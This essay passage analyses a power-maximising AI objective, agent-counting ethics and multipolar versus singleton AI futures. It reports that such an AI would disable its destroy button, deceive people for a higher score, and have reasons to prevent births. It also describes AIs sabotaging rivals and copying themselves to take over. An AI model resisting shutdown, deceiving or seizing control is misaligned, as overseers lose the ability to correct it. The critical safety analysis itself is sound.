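The new measure depends heavily on the list of goals. Every goal counts equally, so reaching the insulin in the closet is worth no more than reaching any other spot. If the list includes owning a car in each of sixteen colors but mentions visiting your sister only once, a can of paint may raise your measured power more than a train ticket to see her. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. They suggest treating every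 possible state of the AI's world model as a goal. That removes the separate list, but the count then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

### Combining several people's power

To combine everyone's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the AI protects people with little power. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set it to 1. A person with I bits of power then contributes 2^(−I), which we can call their shortfall. It is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/16 for someone with 4. In the 2026 version, a person's present state always counts as one goal already attained, so their power can't fall below 0 bits and their shortfall can't exceed 1. P rises as the total shortfall falls.

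| Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Sum of bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 3.98 |

Moving Ana and Ben from 4 bits each to 10 and 1 raises the sum from 8 to 11 but cuts P from 3 to about 1. An AI that maximized P would therefore refuse this trade, even though it increases the sum. No gain for Ana could make up for Ben's loss, because P can't exceed 1 while Ben has only 1 bit. P still rises when Ana gains and Ben loses nothing, so maximizing P doesn't require holding Ana back just to keep them equal.

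Heitzig and Potham show that a few requirements leave little choice about the formula. P must depend only on individual people's power, treat everyone alike and rise whenever anyone gains. If someone's power is the same under two options, that person must not affect which option ranks higher. These requirements mean that the AI ranks options by adding up some function of each person's bits.

Now suppose that everyone's chance of reaching every goal halves. With ζ = 2, everyone loses 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham require that such a change not affect the ranking of options, so the value of a person's bits must grow exponentially, grow linearly, or level off exponentially. Linear growth amounts to adding up everyone's bits, as joint empowerment does.

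Next, shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as the stronger one doesn't end up with less than the other. Only the curve that levels off satisfies this. Adding a person with infinite power must leave P unchanged, so it has to level off at zero. Finally, when one person faces two unrelated situations, P for the two together must equal the sum of P for each, so the formula needs the logarithm in front.

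Someone who thinks power is equally valuable whoever has it would reject the requirement about shifting power to the weak. The derivation shows that they would have to reject it, but gives them no reason to change their mind. The requirements also don't determine how large ξ should be.

That choice matters more than the two-person example suggests. With ξ = 1, no gain to Ana can make up for taking Ben's last choice between two options, if she already has at least two options. But gains to two people can. If Ana and a neighbor have two options each, the AI would take Ben's last choice to give each of them five. In a valley of farmers with 10 bits each, it would reduce Ben from 10 bits to 0 if about 2,050 others gained one bit each. Utilitarians who add up welfare face the same problem when a flood kills Ben but slightly benefits thousands of others.

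Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit of power is safe from k others with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against eight billion, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person. If that person had 1 bit and everyone else had at least 2, it would refuse to take a tenth of a bit from that person even to make everyone else all-powerful. Heitzig and Potham worry that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But with ξ = 1 and a large population, it seems more worrying that the aversion is too weak.

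The formula handles Ana and Ben's sluice gate without counting it twice. Suppose the water is at a middling level, each of them is equally likely to want it high or low, and the AI can either give Ana control or toss a coin to decide whose choice counts. If Ana has control, Ben gets his way only when she agrees with him, which is half the time. If we count the present level as a goal already attained, she has 1.58 bits and he has 0.58. With the coin, each of them gets their way three-quarters of the time and has 1.09 bits. The sum is 2.17 either way, but P rises from 0 to 0.09 with the coin, so the AI would toss it.

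The full objective also covers time and risk. The AI prefers steady power to a boom followed by a collapse, and reliable power to a gamble. It is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the formula will leave out some aspects of power and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice them.

Heitzig and Potham mention using the score as a limit instead of a goal, so that a robot could work for its owner as long as people's combined power didn't fall in the long run. This would suit the owner who dislikes what they lose under joint empowerment. But the limit applies to the combined score, so the robot could still shut one bystander in a hallway if enough other people gained.

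### What such an AI would do

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld with one robot and one human behind a locked door. The human wanted to reach a green square, but the robot wasn't told this and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so the human could pass. But with only one human, P is that human's power multiplied by ξ, so the test couldn't show whether the AI would share power fairly.

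The other predictions come from mathematical analysis of very simple situations, and one concerns how many options an AI should offer. People choose badly from long menus. Goal-attainment power accounts for their mistakes, whereas an AI that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. If someone is about twenty times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, the best menu for ζ = 2 has about 19 options.

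That recommendation is still strange, because this person gets what they want only 53 percent of the time from a menu of 19, compared with 83 percent from a menu of five. Few people would feel empowered by a restaurant that served them the wrong dish almost half the time. The longer menu scores higher because 19 goals at 53 percent add up to more than five at 83 percent, even after the success rates are squared. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the best menu to nine or ten options and raises the success rate to about 70 percent.

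The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose it can do A or B, and the human gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the human doesn't confirm an order, the two start again. If each step of delay reduces C by 1 percent, obeying at once gives each goal a C of 0.89. Asking once raises this to 0.964, while asking twice gives 0.958, so the AI should ask once. In the 2025 paper, the best number was two, because the calculation left out the delay from the first round of questions. In both versions the AI eventually obeys, since a human whose orders it never carried out would have no power over it.

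Its behavior is more worrying when the human wants to switch it off. In the 2025 example, the AI can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. A working button gives the human another option, but a human who presses it loses the AI's help, temporarily or forever. Suppose the human can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and has a 1 percent chance per step of pressing each working button. The AI leaves the pause button working unless the human could attain hardly anything alone, and it always disables the destroy button. If the human has only a 0.1 percent chance per step of pressing the destroy button, the AI leaves it working when the human could attain at least 92 of the 100 goals alone. People would therefore have a working destroy button only if they needed the AI very little or would rarely want to destroy it.

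Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this resistance is undesirable, because the AI resists only when doing so raises people's combined power. But the AI relies on its own model to judge when that is true. A wrong model is one of the best reasons to destroy an AI, and an AI whose model overestimates how much it helps would be especially likely to disable the button that destroys it. The pause button helps only if people can repair the AI while it is paused.

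A similar calculation applies to self-harm. The AI would give someone with about 100 attainable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance of their taking it were below about one in a million per step. The person who wants to die after five hundred good years would therefore get no more help from this AI than from one that maximized their options.

The AI might also lie to people for their own good. Suppose Ana and Ben can each insist on getting their way or give in. If both insist, each has a one-in-six chance of getting what they want. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If both give in, each has a three-in-four chance. Someone who expects the other to insist does better by giving in, so the AI can get both to give in by telling each that the other will insist. This produces a higher score than any outcome in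 which they predict each other correctly. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs, which implies that the power formula alone doesn't rule out the deception.

They also expect that the AI could gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. P includes only human power, so the AI's own power doesn't lower the score unless it leaves people with less power. In the 2026 paper on goal revelation, Heitzig and two coauthors say they do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

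### Who is on the list

Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and who counts as human to arise when an AI deals with very large numbers of people. They leave those questions open. They also don't make the following inference from their formula with ξ = 1.

Suppose Ana is the only person and has 3 bits of power. Her shortfall is 1/8, so P is 3. Then Ben is born and also has 3 bits. The total shortfall is now 1/4, and P falls to 2, although Ana has lost nothing and Ben has plenty of options. Any newcomer lowers P, because everyone with less than infinite power has some shortfall. If N people have I bits each, P equals I − log₂ N, so doubling the population lowers P by one bit unless everyone's power rises by a bit.

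Adding a person with finite power lowers P because the formula requires that adding a person with infinite power leave P unchanged. The formula works like a critical-level view of welfare with an infinite critical level, which nobody reaches.

An AI with this objective would have a reason to prevent births. Having a child may be one of Ana's goals, so stopping her would reduce her power, but the resulting increase in her shortfall would be smaller than the shortfall a child would add. If she goes from eight attainable goals to seven, her shortfall rises from 1/8 to 1/7, an increase of about 0.02, while a child with 3 bits of power would add 0.125.

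All of this assumes that Ben joins the list when he is born. If he is on it beforehand, with 0 bits, the result reverses.

| | P if only living people are on the list | P if Ana and Ben are always on it |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ana is alive | 3 | −0.17 |
| Both are alive | 2 | 2 |

If Ben is on the list before he is born, he has a shortfall of 1, which brings the total to 1.125 and P to about −0.17. His birth then raises P to 2. Both columns have the same people with the same powers and differ only in the list.

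The table also covers Ben's death. If the AI takes him off the list when he dies, P rises from 2 to 3, so killing him improves the score. If everyone dies and the list is empty, the total shortfall is zero and P is infinite. The dead therefore have to stay on the list at 0 bits, so that Ben's death lowers P from 2 to −0.17. The 2025 paper already treats a person in a permanent coma in much the same way, as someone who can attain only one goal, staying alive, and so has 0 bits.

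If the list keeps the dead but adds people only at birth, births score even worse. Ben would add a shortfall of 1/8 during his life and 1 forever after. A designer could avoid this by fixing the list on the day the AI starts running, much as some philosophers count only people who already exist. A birth would then add no shortfall of its own, but the AI would also ignore the power of everyone born later, and within about a century almost everyone on its list would be dead.

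Another possible repair is to average the shortfall over everyone on the list. A newcomer as powerful as everyone else would then leave the score unchanged. But an infinitely powerful newcomer would raise the score, which breaks one of Heitzig and Potham's requirements. And if the dead were removed from the list, the AI could improve the average by killing anyone with less power than the rest.

If the list includes unborn people, we have to decide which ones. If it includes every possible person, any birth that gives someone I > 0 bits is an improvement, worth 1 − 2^(−I). A person with 3 bits adds 0.875, and a person with a hundredth of a bit adds about 0.007. So 127 people with almost no choices count for more than one person with eight good ones, which is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion with power in place of welfare.

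The best number of people to share a fixed pool of resources also depends on who is on the list. Suppose a person with r units has r options. If every possible person is on the list, each birth is worth 1 − 1/r, and the total value of a hundred units is highest when fifty people share them. If we instead measure each person's options in bits and add them up, the best number is 37. If only the living are on the list and at least one person must be alive, the best number is one, and that person should have all hundred units.

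If Ana could copy herself and her copies counted as human, designers would have to decide when the copies join the AI's list of humans. Adding copies only when someone makes them would give the AI a reason to stop her from making any, while listing every possible copy from the start would give it a reason to help her make as many as possible.

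## Empowering every agent, whatever it wants

Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a list of the humans whose power it protects. Jacob Cannell, whose main argument is also about empowering humans, has suggested that an AI could do without such a list and try to "empower any/all external agency in the world". He suggested this in a comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a post proposing that an AI ask whether each choice gives more options to "the highest number of beings". Few proposals come closer to valuing more agents, and more powerful ones, for their own sake.

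### Who counts, and for how much

Cannell would weight agents "roughly by observational evidence for that agency". Anything that behaves as if it has goals would therefore count a little, and more convincing behavior would give it more weight. He thinks human altruism works much the same way, and that children can feel real empathy for a lifeless object because they imagine it as an agent.

Even if an AI gives each thermostat a weight of only 0.02 and Ana a weight of 1, fifty thermostats together count as much as she does. Evidence of agency is also a poor guide to who needs help. A paralyzed patient who can't speak shows far less of it than a toy robot that begs for new batteries.

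Cannell also wants to allow for people caring about each other. He suggests a calculation like PageRank, which rates a web page by the ratings of the pages that link to it. Suppose Ana gives half her concern to her own interests and half to whatever Ben cares about, and Ben does the same with her. Ana's concern then works out to two-thirds for herself and one-third for Ben. But if each cares only about whatever the other cares about, the calculation has no starting point and any answer fits.

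"Maximizing the Number of Agents as a Long-Term Value" counts beings, including wildlife, but maximizing their number doesn't settle how to weigh them. An AI might have to choose between giving a hundred beings one more option each and giving fifty beings ten more each. The post's deeper aim is for the universe to pass through as many different states as possible over its history, and by this measure a cat and a chair add more variety than a cat and a dog. In this view, beings matter largely because ecosystems produce variety, so a thousand similar beings would add little, just as extra copies of Vergil add little to a library in Leibniz's example. But agony also comes in many varieties, and the post ranks diversity as the most basic layer of its scheme, where it overrides the layers above it, including human well-being.

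Pumo's *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism* starts with agents that feel nothing. If a chess program wants to win, beating it repeatedly looks like torture, and a universe full of tiny programs that instantly get what they want looks like paradise. Pumo finds both conclusions absurd and argues that what is good for agents is more agency, which each agent experiences as more choice. A chess program can't do much except as an extension of someone else, so Pumo classes it as a tool, and the best anyone can do for a tool is use it. Pumo and the essay's editor, Chase Carter, call all this extremely speculative.

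In Pumo's view, everything with some agency counts, but its weight depends on what it adds to the agency of the whole system it belongs to. Suppose a person were taken apart and each cell kept alive in its own box, with a simulated environment that offers every choice the cell can handle. Pumo holds that even infinitely many boxed cells would have less agency than a plant, let alone a person, because the cells can't affect each other. So no number of isolated simple agents can outweigh a rich, connected society, and Pumo concludes that there is no Repugnant Conclusion.

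The claim about the boxes is hard to reconcile with Pumo's own measure, the number of "available configuration states". If each boxed cell can be in two states, n cells can be in 2ⁿ states, which exceeds the number a human can reach once n is large enough. Boxed cells can't write a symphony, but a human can't put a trillion boxed cells into every possible arrangement, so Pumo needs a further reason to count symphonies for more. Pumo may well be right that they count for more, but without a formula, the essay doesn't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion.

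Pumo also gives exact backups less weight than irreplaceable individuals, and would generally save the more intelligent of two beings unless it would be easy to make more of that one. For Pumo, pain matters mainly because it destroys agency, by traumatizing people and making them afraid to act. This explains why most suffering matters, but it seems to give a person no grounds for complaint if their agony leaves all their choices intact.

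The view's implications about slavery are more attractive. Suppose someone creates a servant who wants only to obey and feels constant bliss. The servant never wanted anything else, so nobody has broken its will, and everyone's preferences are satisfied. Pumo still thinks creating the servant is wrong, because its brain could have supported a free agent. On this view, people may give up their options if they can reverse the decision. Someone could spend trillions of years as a medieval peasant with no memory of any other life, as long as they regularly get their memory back and are asked whether they want to continue.

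### Moral standing without feelings

Others share Pumo's view that an agent without feelings could be a moral patient. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* describes the position that an entity can deserve moral consideration for its preferences, desires and goals even if it isn't conscious. Some people hold this position because they suspect that consciousness, as usually understood, doesn't exist. If so, something else must explain why humans matter, and desires are an obvious candidate. A commenter there replies that caring about others may simply be caring about their consciousness. If consciousness turned out not to exist, the commenter would mostly move toward less altruistic views.

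In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) set a much higher bar than having a desire. They use political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so an AI without feelings could in principle be a person with moral status equal to ours. They think no current AI qualifies, and that one probably won't unless developers deliberately design it to. The AI would also have to last. A model that runs for a few minutes might feel something in that time, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

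This account doesn't support adding up agency. Thermostats and chess programs don't meet the threshold for personhood, and someone who does meet it doesn't become more of a person by gaining more options. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans, since they may need different things to survive and cooperate for different reasons.

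In the 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more practical reason not to insist that agents have feelings. Aliens might examine our brains and decide that we lack the exact mental architecture they think matters. We wouldn't accept that this entitled them to torture us, so we should be careful about dismissing other minds on the same grounds. Carlsmith would look instead at how sophisticated an agent is and whether it would have made a good partner for cooperation, but admits that this is hand-waving.

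### The AI that copies itself

Suppose someone builds an AI that wants only to make satisfied copies of itself. If its satisfaction counts as much as ours, there seems to be little reason to align AI with human values, since it might be easier to build this AI and let it take over.

A hypothetical data center with a million units of computing power could run a thousand humanlike minds, each of which uses a thousand units, gets three-quarters of what it wants and has 50 bits of power. It could instead run a million copies of a tiny agent that feels nothing, wants only to make one more copy of itself and can do nothing else. Each copy makes the next until the computers are full, so only the last one doesn't get what it wants.

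| | Humanlike minds | Tiny copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total satisfaction, at most 1 per agent | 750 | 999,999 |
| Total power in bits | 50,000 | 0 |
| Total pleasure, if the humanlike minds enjoy life | Above zero | 0 |

Someone who counts agents or satisfied preferences should choose the copies. Adding up power favors the humanlike minds until someone gives each copy a two-setting switch, which adds a million bits to the copies' total.

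Most AIs with strange goals wouldn't produce this result. A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal, would use the data center to make paperclips and would copy itself only if that helped. The copier scores well because its wish takes few resources to grant and granting it creates another agent with the same wish. If each copy also wanted a large pile of paperclips, there would be far fewer satisfied copies.

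Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind that wants only a button pressed. Like the copier, it is easy to satisfy. A mind that wants the universe to contain "at least fourteen stars" is even easier to satisfy, because the universe already does. Preferences of superhuman strength are harder to make sense of, because we can measure how strongly someone wants something only against their other wants. Giving every agent an equal say prevents one mind from outweighing everyone else by caring more intensely. But it also gives a digital thermostat as much say as a person, which makes multiplying tiny agents more effective. Weighting agents by their bargaining power would avoid this, but it comes close to "might makes right" and would leave the weak with very little.

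Requiring feelings is the most natural way to exclude the copier, but someone then has to work out which machines feel, and an artificial person without feelings would count for nothing, however just and thoughtful it was. The requirement also doesn't protect humans if the copies do feel, because they might be super-beneficiaries, a danger that AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* raises too.

Another response is to discount manufactured desires. Philosophers already exclude some preferences, such as sadistic ones or an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. This fits Pumo's judgment that a willing slave's desire to obey doesn't justify creating them. But parents, schools and advertisers shape human wishes too, and an AI's wish for friendship is no less its own because an engineer planned it. A rule against trivial wishes is easier to defend but also easier to evade.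 Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give a mind desires for love, knowledge and achievement, satisfy them with few resources in virtual reality, and add a second-order wish to have those desires. Excluding that mind would require explaining what is wrong with its life.

The remaining option is to count only agents who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the idea by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the copier does no good by multiplying. But a strict version leaves future generations unprotected, as in the case of the ruined soil. And once the copies exist, they count too, so a company that wanted more resources for its AI could make a million copies first and argue about their claims afterward.

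Milder versions, which are easier to accept, give existing people extra weight, or recognize a duty to prevent bad lives but none to create good ones. But Shulman and Bostrom describe one version that requires the future to contain at least as much happiness as misery, which could mean creating huge numbers of happy minds to offset the unhappy ones. If the copier's successors were sometimes miserable, we might have to create additional happy copies to compensate.

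### Possible people, paperclips and sadists

Giving everyone's preferences equal standing is appealing, as Carlsmith explains. If there are no objective facts about what is good, an altruist who decides what is good for other people seems to be imposing their own will on them. Suppose Ana would rather you spent a thousand dollars on flood relief than on a holiday for her. Buying her the holiday "for her own good" would be an odd way to be generous. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, avoids this by letting each person decide what counts as helping them. But Carlsmith rejects the pure version because of what it implies about possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists.

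Possible agents are hard to account for because an agent can have preferences about worlds in which it never exists. Suppose the steel needed to build a paperclip maximizer could instead make a million paperclips, and the machine would make only 900,000 in its lifetime. To do what it would prefer, you would leave it unbuilt and make the million paperclips yourself. But for every possible agent that wants paperclips, another wants none. Counting all their preferences might cancel everything out, or give no answer at all.

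If agents instead count only when someone creates them, the best plan is again to fill computers with minds that want two plus two to equal four. And if the aim is only to avoid frustrated preferences, an empty universe is better than a utopia in which one person gets a paper cut.

Paperclip maximizers are a problem for preference utilitarianism even if nobody creates more of them. Suppose a vast number already exist in distant galaxies. They will never meet us or learn what we do, but each wants more paperclips everywhere. With enough of them, a preference utilitarian who could either save a city or build a paperclip factory would have to build the factory. It's fine to make a few paperclips for a stranger who loves them, but much harder to accept that what we should do with our lives depends on which goals happen to be common in places we'll never see.

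Counting every agent's wishes can also justify making someone suffer, which is worse than waste. Suppose many people across the universe want someone to suffer in a desert none of them will ever visit. If the victim's wish not to suffer has a strength of 1,000 and each sadist's wish has a strength of 0.001, just over a million sadists outweigh the victim. Most people would ignore sadistic wishes. That seems right, but whoever decides which wishes to ignore is using their own values, which the pure version was meant to avoid.

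Carlsmith keeps a more modest view, that aliens' not wanting us to kill them is in itself a reason not to, even if their values are nothing like ours and we could get away with it. He thinks we should also help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so. This doesn't require us to adopt their goals, especially if the goals are evil and not merely pointless.

Giving sadists' wishes less weight won't protect their victim if we keep adding sadists. If each sadist's wish counts for only a hundredth as much as before, a hundred times as many sadists will still outweigh the victim. The same is true of any fixed weight above zero. To protect the victim, we need to give sadistic wishes no weight at all or limit what any number of wishes can justify.

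### Agents whose power comes from others

A view that values power regardless of what agents want still faces these problems, because some agents gain power by taking it from others. Under Cannell's weights, a conquering AI would count heavily, because conquest is excellent evidence of agency.

Pumo responds by counting hostile goals as negative, so a paperclip maximizer is worse than a rock, and gets worse as it becomes more capable. The problem is that it would sacrifice everything else for paperclips, not that it wants them, since a good world contains some paperclips. Pumo would prefer to remove that goal and save the rest of the mind, and would accept destroying the whole mind only if nobody could separate the two. This is sensible for paperclip maximizers but riskier as a general rule, because Pumo holds that any departure from the good of the whole system reduces agency to some degree.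 Applying that rule requires someone to judge what the good of the whole requires, which tyrants have often claimed to know.

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each have 32 options, or 5 bits of power. Then Ana gets a device that lets her control everything Ben does. She can now choose any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which gives her 10 bits and leaves Ben with none. The total is still 10 bits, so if we judge outcomes by adding up everyone's power, enslaving Ben is neither good nor bad. If perfect coordination of their movements also doubles the number of things Ana can bring about, she has 11 bits, and enslaving him counts as an improvement.

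Pumo thinks slavery reduces the agency of the whole system because it puts all the decisions in one place. That is a good reason to object to slavery, but counting the states the system can reach doesn't capture this concentration of decisions, since Ana and Ben can produce the same 1,024 combinations whether or not she controls him. An inequality-averse formula like Heitzig and Potham's would protect Ben here, but it wouldn't always protect him against a large enough crowd.

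We could instead count only compatible freedoms, the powers an agent can use without taking away anyone else's. This would include Ana's 5 bits over her own actions but not her control of Ben. Or we could treat rights as constraints rather than as part of the sum, so that an AI maximizes the total only among options in which nobody enslaves anybody.

| | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Net total | Compatible freedoms only | With a right against slavery |
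|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | Allowed |
| Ana controls Ben | 11 | 0 | 11 | 5 | Forbidden |

Now suppose that controlling Ben gives Ana 1,000 bits. The net total becomes 1,000, but the last two columns don't change. Both methods select a world with 10 bits of power over one with 1,000, so neither simply maximizes the amount of power that exists. Compatible freedoms does maximize a quantity, but it counts only power that doesn't come at others' expense, and the value of power alone can't explain why the rest should count for nothing.

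Counting compatible freedoms also works badly when people share something. Ana can't set the sluice gate high while Ben sets it low, so neither one's control over it is fully compatible with the other's. If their control counts for nothing, an AI loses nothing by welding the gate shut. And because the method still adds up people's freedoms, it can sacrifice Ben for a higher total. Closing the road to his farm might take 5 bits from him and give six neighbors a quiet lane and one harmless new bit each.

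Rights can rule that out too, but someone has to decide what belongs to whom. Carlsmith observes that theories of what makes the whole world good usually leave out such boundaries. If you care about total pleasure, a neighbor who collects stamps when he could be enjoying Mozart is wasting his evening, but a liberal society lets him do it. Carlsmith admits that the details are difficult. It isn't obvious whether wild animals have a right to their territory, or how far a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers.

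Protecting rights also raises the question of what an AI may do to protect them. If it tries to minimize violations, it might enslave Ben to stop Ana from enslaving two other people, which again weighs Ben's freedom against the total for others. If it must never violate a right itself, it has to leave Ben alone and find another way to stop Ana. It can still use force against her, since most people accept necessary and proportionate force against an attacker.

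Even perfectly secure rights don't settle who gets the rest of the universe. Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips and are kind, cooperative and law-abiding. They work hard, their numbers grow quickly, and they come to own most of the economy without cheating anyone. Everyone else keeps a generous private space, but nearly all the resources of the future become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though very different from an AI killing everyone. The group has broken no rules, and fighting it as if it were an invader would be wrong. The copier could also acquire most of the future's resources without breaking any rules, if it bought its computers honestly.

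## A future of many AI agents instead of one

If the copier bought most of the future's resources, the future would contain an enormous number of agents, but nearly all of them would want the same thing. The number of agents can therefore be very different from the number of independent powers. A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker that no rival can resist, could fill the supercluster with Bostrom's 10³⁸ digital people if it wanted to, while a thousand rival AIs might leave most of it empty because they spent their resources on weapons. Someone who only wants as many agents as possible has no reason in principle to care which arrangement produces them, but someone who wants agents to be powerful has a reason to prefer rivals, because a singleton would decide what options everyone else has.

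### Monotheism and polytheism

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, uses the terms AI monotheism and AI polytheism for two possible futures. Under monotheism, one AI ends up in control of everything. Under polytheism, many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long time. There might be a handful of them or trillions.

People get only one chance to give a singleton good values. Millidge points out that with many AIs, people can learn from the flaws of the first when they build the second and third. A company that finishes second in the race loses some customers but keeps its say in the future. A rogue AI might then resemble a human criminal, harmful but containable, so long as most other AIs behave well and attack isn't much easier than defense.

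The drawback is that competition may put well-behaved AIs at a disadvantage. Suppose half of all AI-owned wealth belongs to AIs that reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a year. The other half belongs to AIs that spend a tenth of their income on helping humans, so they grow by 9 percent. After about 500 years, the helpful AIs own only 1 percent of the wealth. Their smaller share matters a great deal if the AIs are fighting over a fixed supply of energy, but perhaps not much if there is room for everyone to grow.

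Whether we get many AI agents or one depends partly on how quickly AI can improve itself. Suppose the leading AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It will be twice as capable as the rival if its capability doubles every six months, but 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. Millidge leans weakly against very fast self-improvement, because training a new model has taken months and extra effort has brought diminishing returns. This assumes that AIs will improve themselves much as companies improve them now, and Millidge acknowledges that an AI might learn to think better without retraining. The leader would also have to use its intelligence to gain control before its rivals caught up, perhaps by sabotaging their computers.

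### Whether competition preserves kindness

The writer Scott Alexander has warned that fierce competition among AIs could eliminate every value that doesn't help them gain resources and reproduce. In a talk in December 2025, Millidge questioned this by pointing to plankton. Plankton species compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, yet there are many of them, and no single species has displaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. And once a species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

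Plankton presumably have no values, but humans do, and humans also evolved through long and brutal competition. Affection helps animals form alliances, curiosity and play help them explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Millidge even defends envy, because it makes a group resist anyone who becomes too powerful. If these drives solve problems that any competing agents face, societies of AIs might develop similar ones.

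Honest trade between AIs depends largely on repeated dealings. Suppose two AIs gain 3 each if they trade honestly. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If they will never meet again, each does best to cheat. But if a cheat permanently loses the other's trust, each does better by trading honestly as long as the chance of another deal after each one is more than 50 percent.

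Millidge lists further conditions. No agent can be strong enough to ignore the rest, although an AI stronger than any other agent may still be weaker than all the others together. Agents must be able to remember and talk to each other, and their wishes must not be completely opposed, or there would be nothing to trade. Agents also must not be too good at calculating. Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out, case by case, when stealing would benefit them. AIs that could work this out might cooperate just as much without having values in the ordinary sense.

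One commenter thought this could become a problem even if AIs weren't superintelligent. People drop habits as soon as the habits stop being useful, as when they switch to a better calendar. An AI that cooperated only for its own benefit would betray its partner as soon as cooperating stopped benefiting it, for example in what it knew to be their last deal. A real friend cares about you for your own sake, and that kind of care doesn't follow from the benefits of trade.

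Copying adds to the problem. A human who gets rich hires other people, who have their own wishes, but an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself. The commenter compared this to a zombie horde that makes more zombies. Suppose a thousand AIs with different values each double their numbers every month, and one other AI quadruples its numbers. After ten months, about half of all AIs are copies of the fast one, and after twenty months 99.9 percent are. There are then 1.1 trillion AIs, which meets the goal of having many agents, but nearly all of them share one set of values. Other AIs might specialize against the copies, as plankton do against a common species, but unlike plankton, copies of one mind can plan a joint response.

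Merging reduces the number of agents but may preserve some of their values. Millidge doubts that anyone who doesn't care about paperclips would join a mind that does. Another commenter replied that an AI that loves staples and has 1 percent of the bargaining power might accept a merged mind that cares 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples. But if the merged mind scores 0.99 for each paperclip and 0.01 for each staple, and both need the same amount of steel, it will never make a staple. To get 1 percent of the steel, the staple lover would have to demand a fixed share, or a formula in which each extra paperclip counts for less than the one before.

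Enough mergers would produce a singleton. Millidge argues that empires stop growing largely because rulers can't trust their generals and tax collectors, a problem that an AI could avoid by sending a copy of itself. Minds might then combine into super-minds, as single cells once combined into animals. But a mind made of computers surrounding a star could complete only about one thought every few minutes, because light takes that long to cross it. A copy sent to another star might develop its own aims, and some part of a super-mind might start reproducing for its own benefit, like a cancer. Millidge still expects a singleton to become more likely over time, because once one exists, its rivals are unlikely to return.

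This cooperation might not include humans. One commenter compared it to agreements between corporations, which are useful to people but would be worth nothing in a world of only corporations. Millidge admits to having no good answer, but suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part. Millidge also suggests building as many well-aligned AIs as possible, because they would have strong reasons to unite against any AI that wanted to turn the world into paperclips.

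### Whether a singleton could hold together

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy argues that no singleton could last, because no mind or government can stay unified without an enemy.

One reason is that values become less clear as the world changes. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but liberty helped create a world in which it is much less clear what the word means. An AI that transformed the world would undermine the concepts in its own goals far more quickly. Another reason is that a large mind would need specialized parts, which would compete with each other. A country's army, spies and cities fight over money even when they agree about ultimate goals. An outside threat can make them cooperate, but a singleton would have no outside threats, so its parts would fight each other for control.

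Tivy also cites limits on what any formal system can prove about itself, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem. Tivy takes these results to suggest that no mind could guarantee its own unity, and notes that researchers spent years looking for a design that could, then gave up.

These are good reasons to doubt that a singleton would last forever, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one could last ten thousand years, which would be long enough to settle what happens to everyone now alive. The theorems limit what a system can prove, and a mind can be reliable without a proof that it always will be. Löb's theorem has helped researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, design simple programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Most of the evidence for disunity comes from human minds and institutions, whose members can't copy themselves or read each other's thoughts.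 Those two abilities are why Millidge expects much larger minds.

If Tivy is right, many powers are more likely than one. Tivy argues separately that they may also be better. Evolution made us and everything we value, so if our values are good, perhaps the process that produced them is good too, including the wars and deaths that stop anyone from overthrowing it. Yudkowsky thinks instead that evolution gave us good values by accident and that nothing else in the universe will protect them. Tivy says that no formal argument can settle the question and that accepting either answer takes a leap of faith. Someone unwilling to take that leap could object that evolution also produced smallpox. But Tivy already counts war as part of the good process, so it is hard to see how smallpox or anything else would change the verdict.

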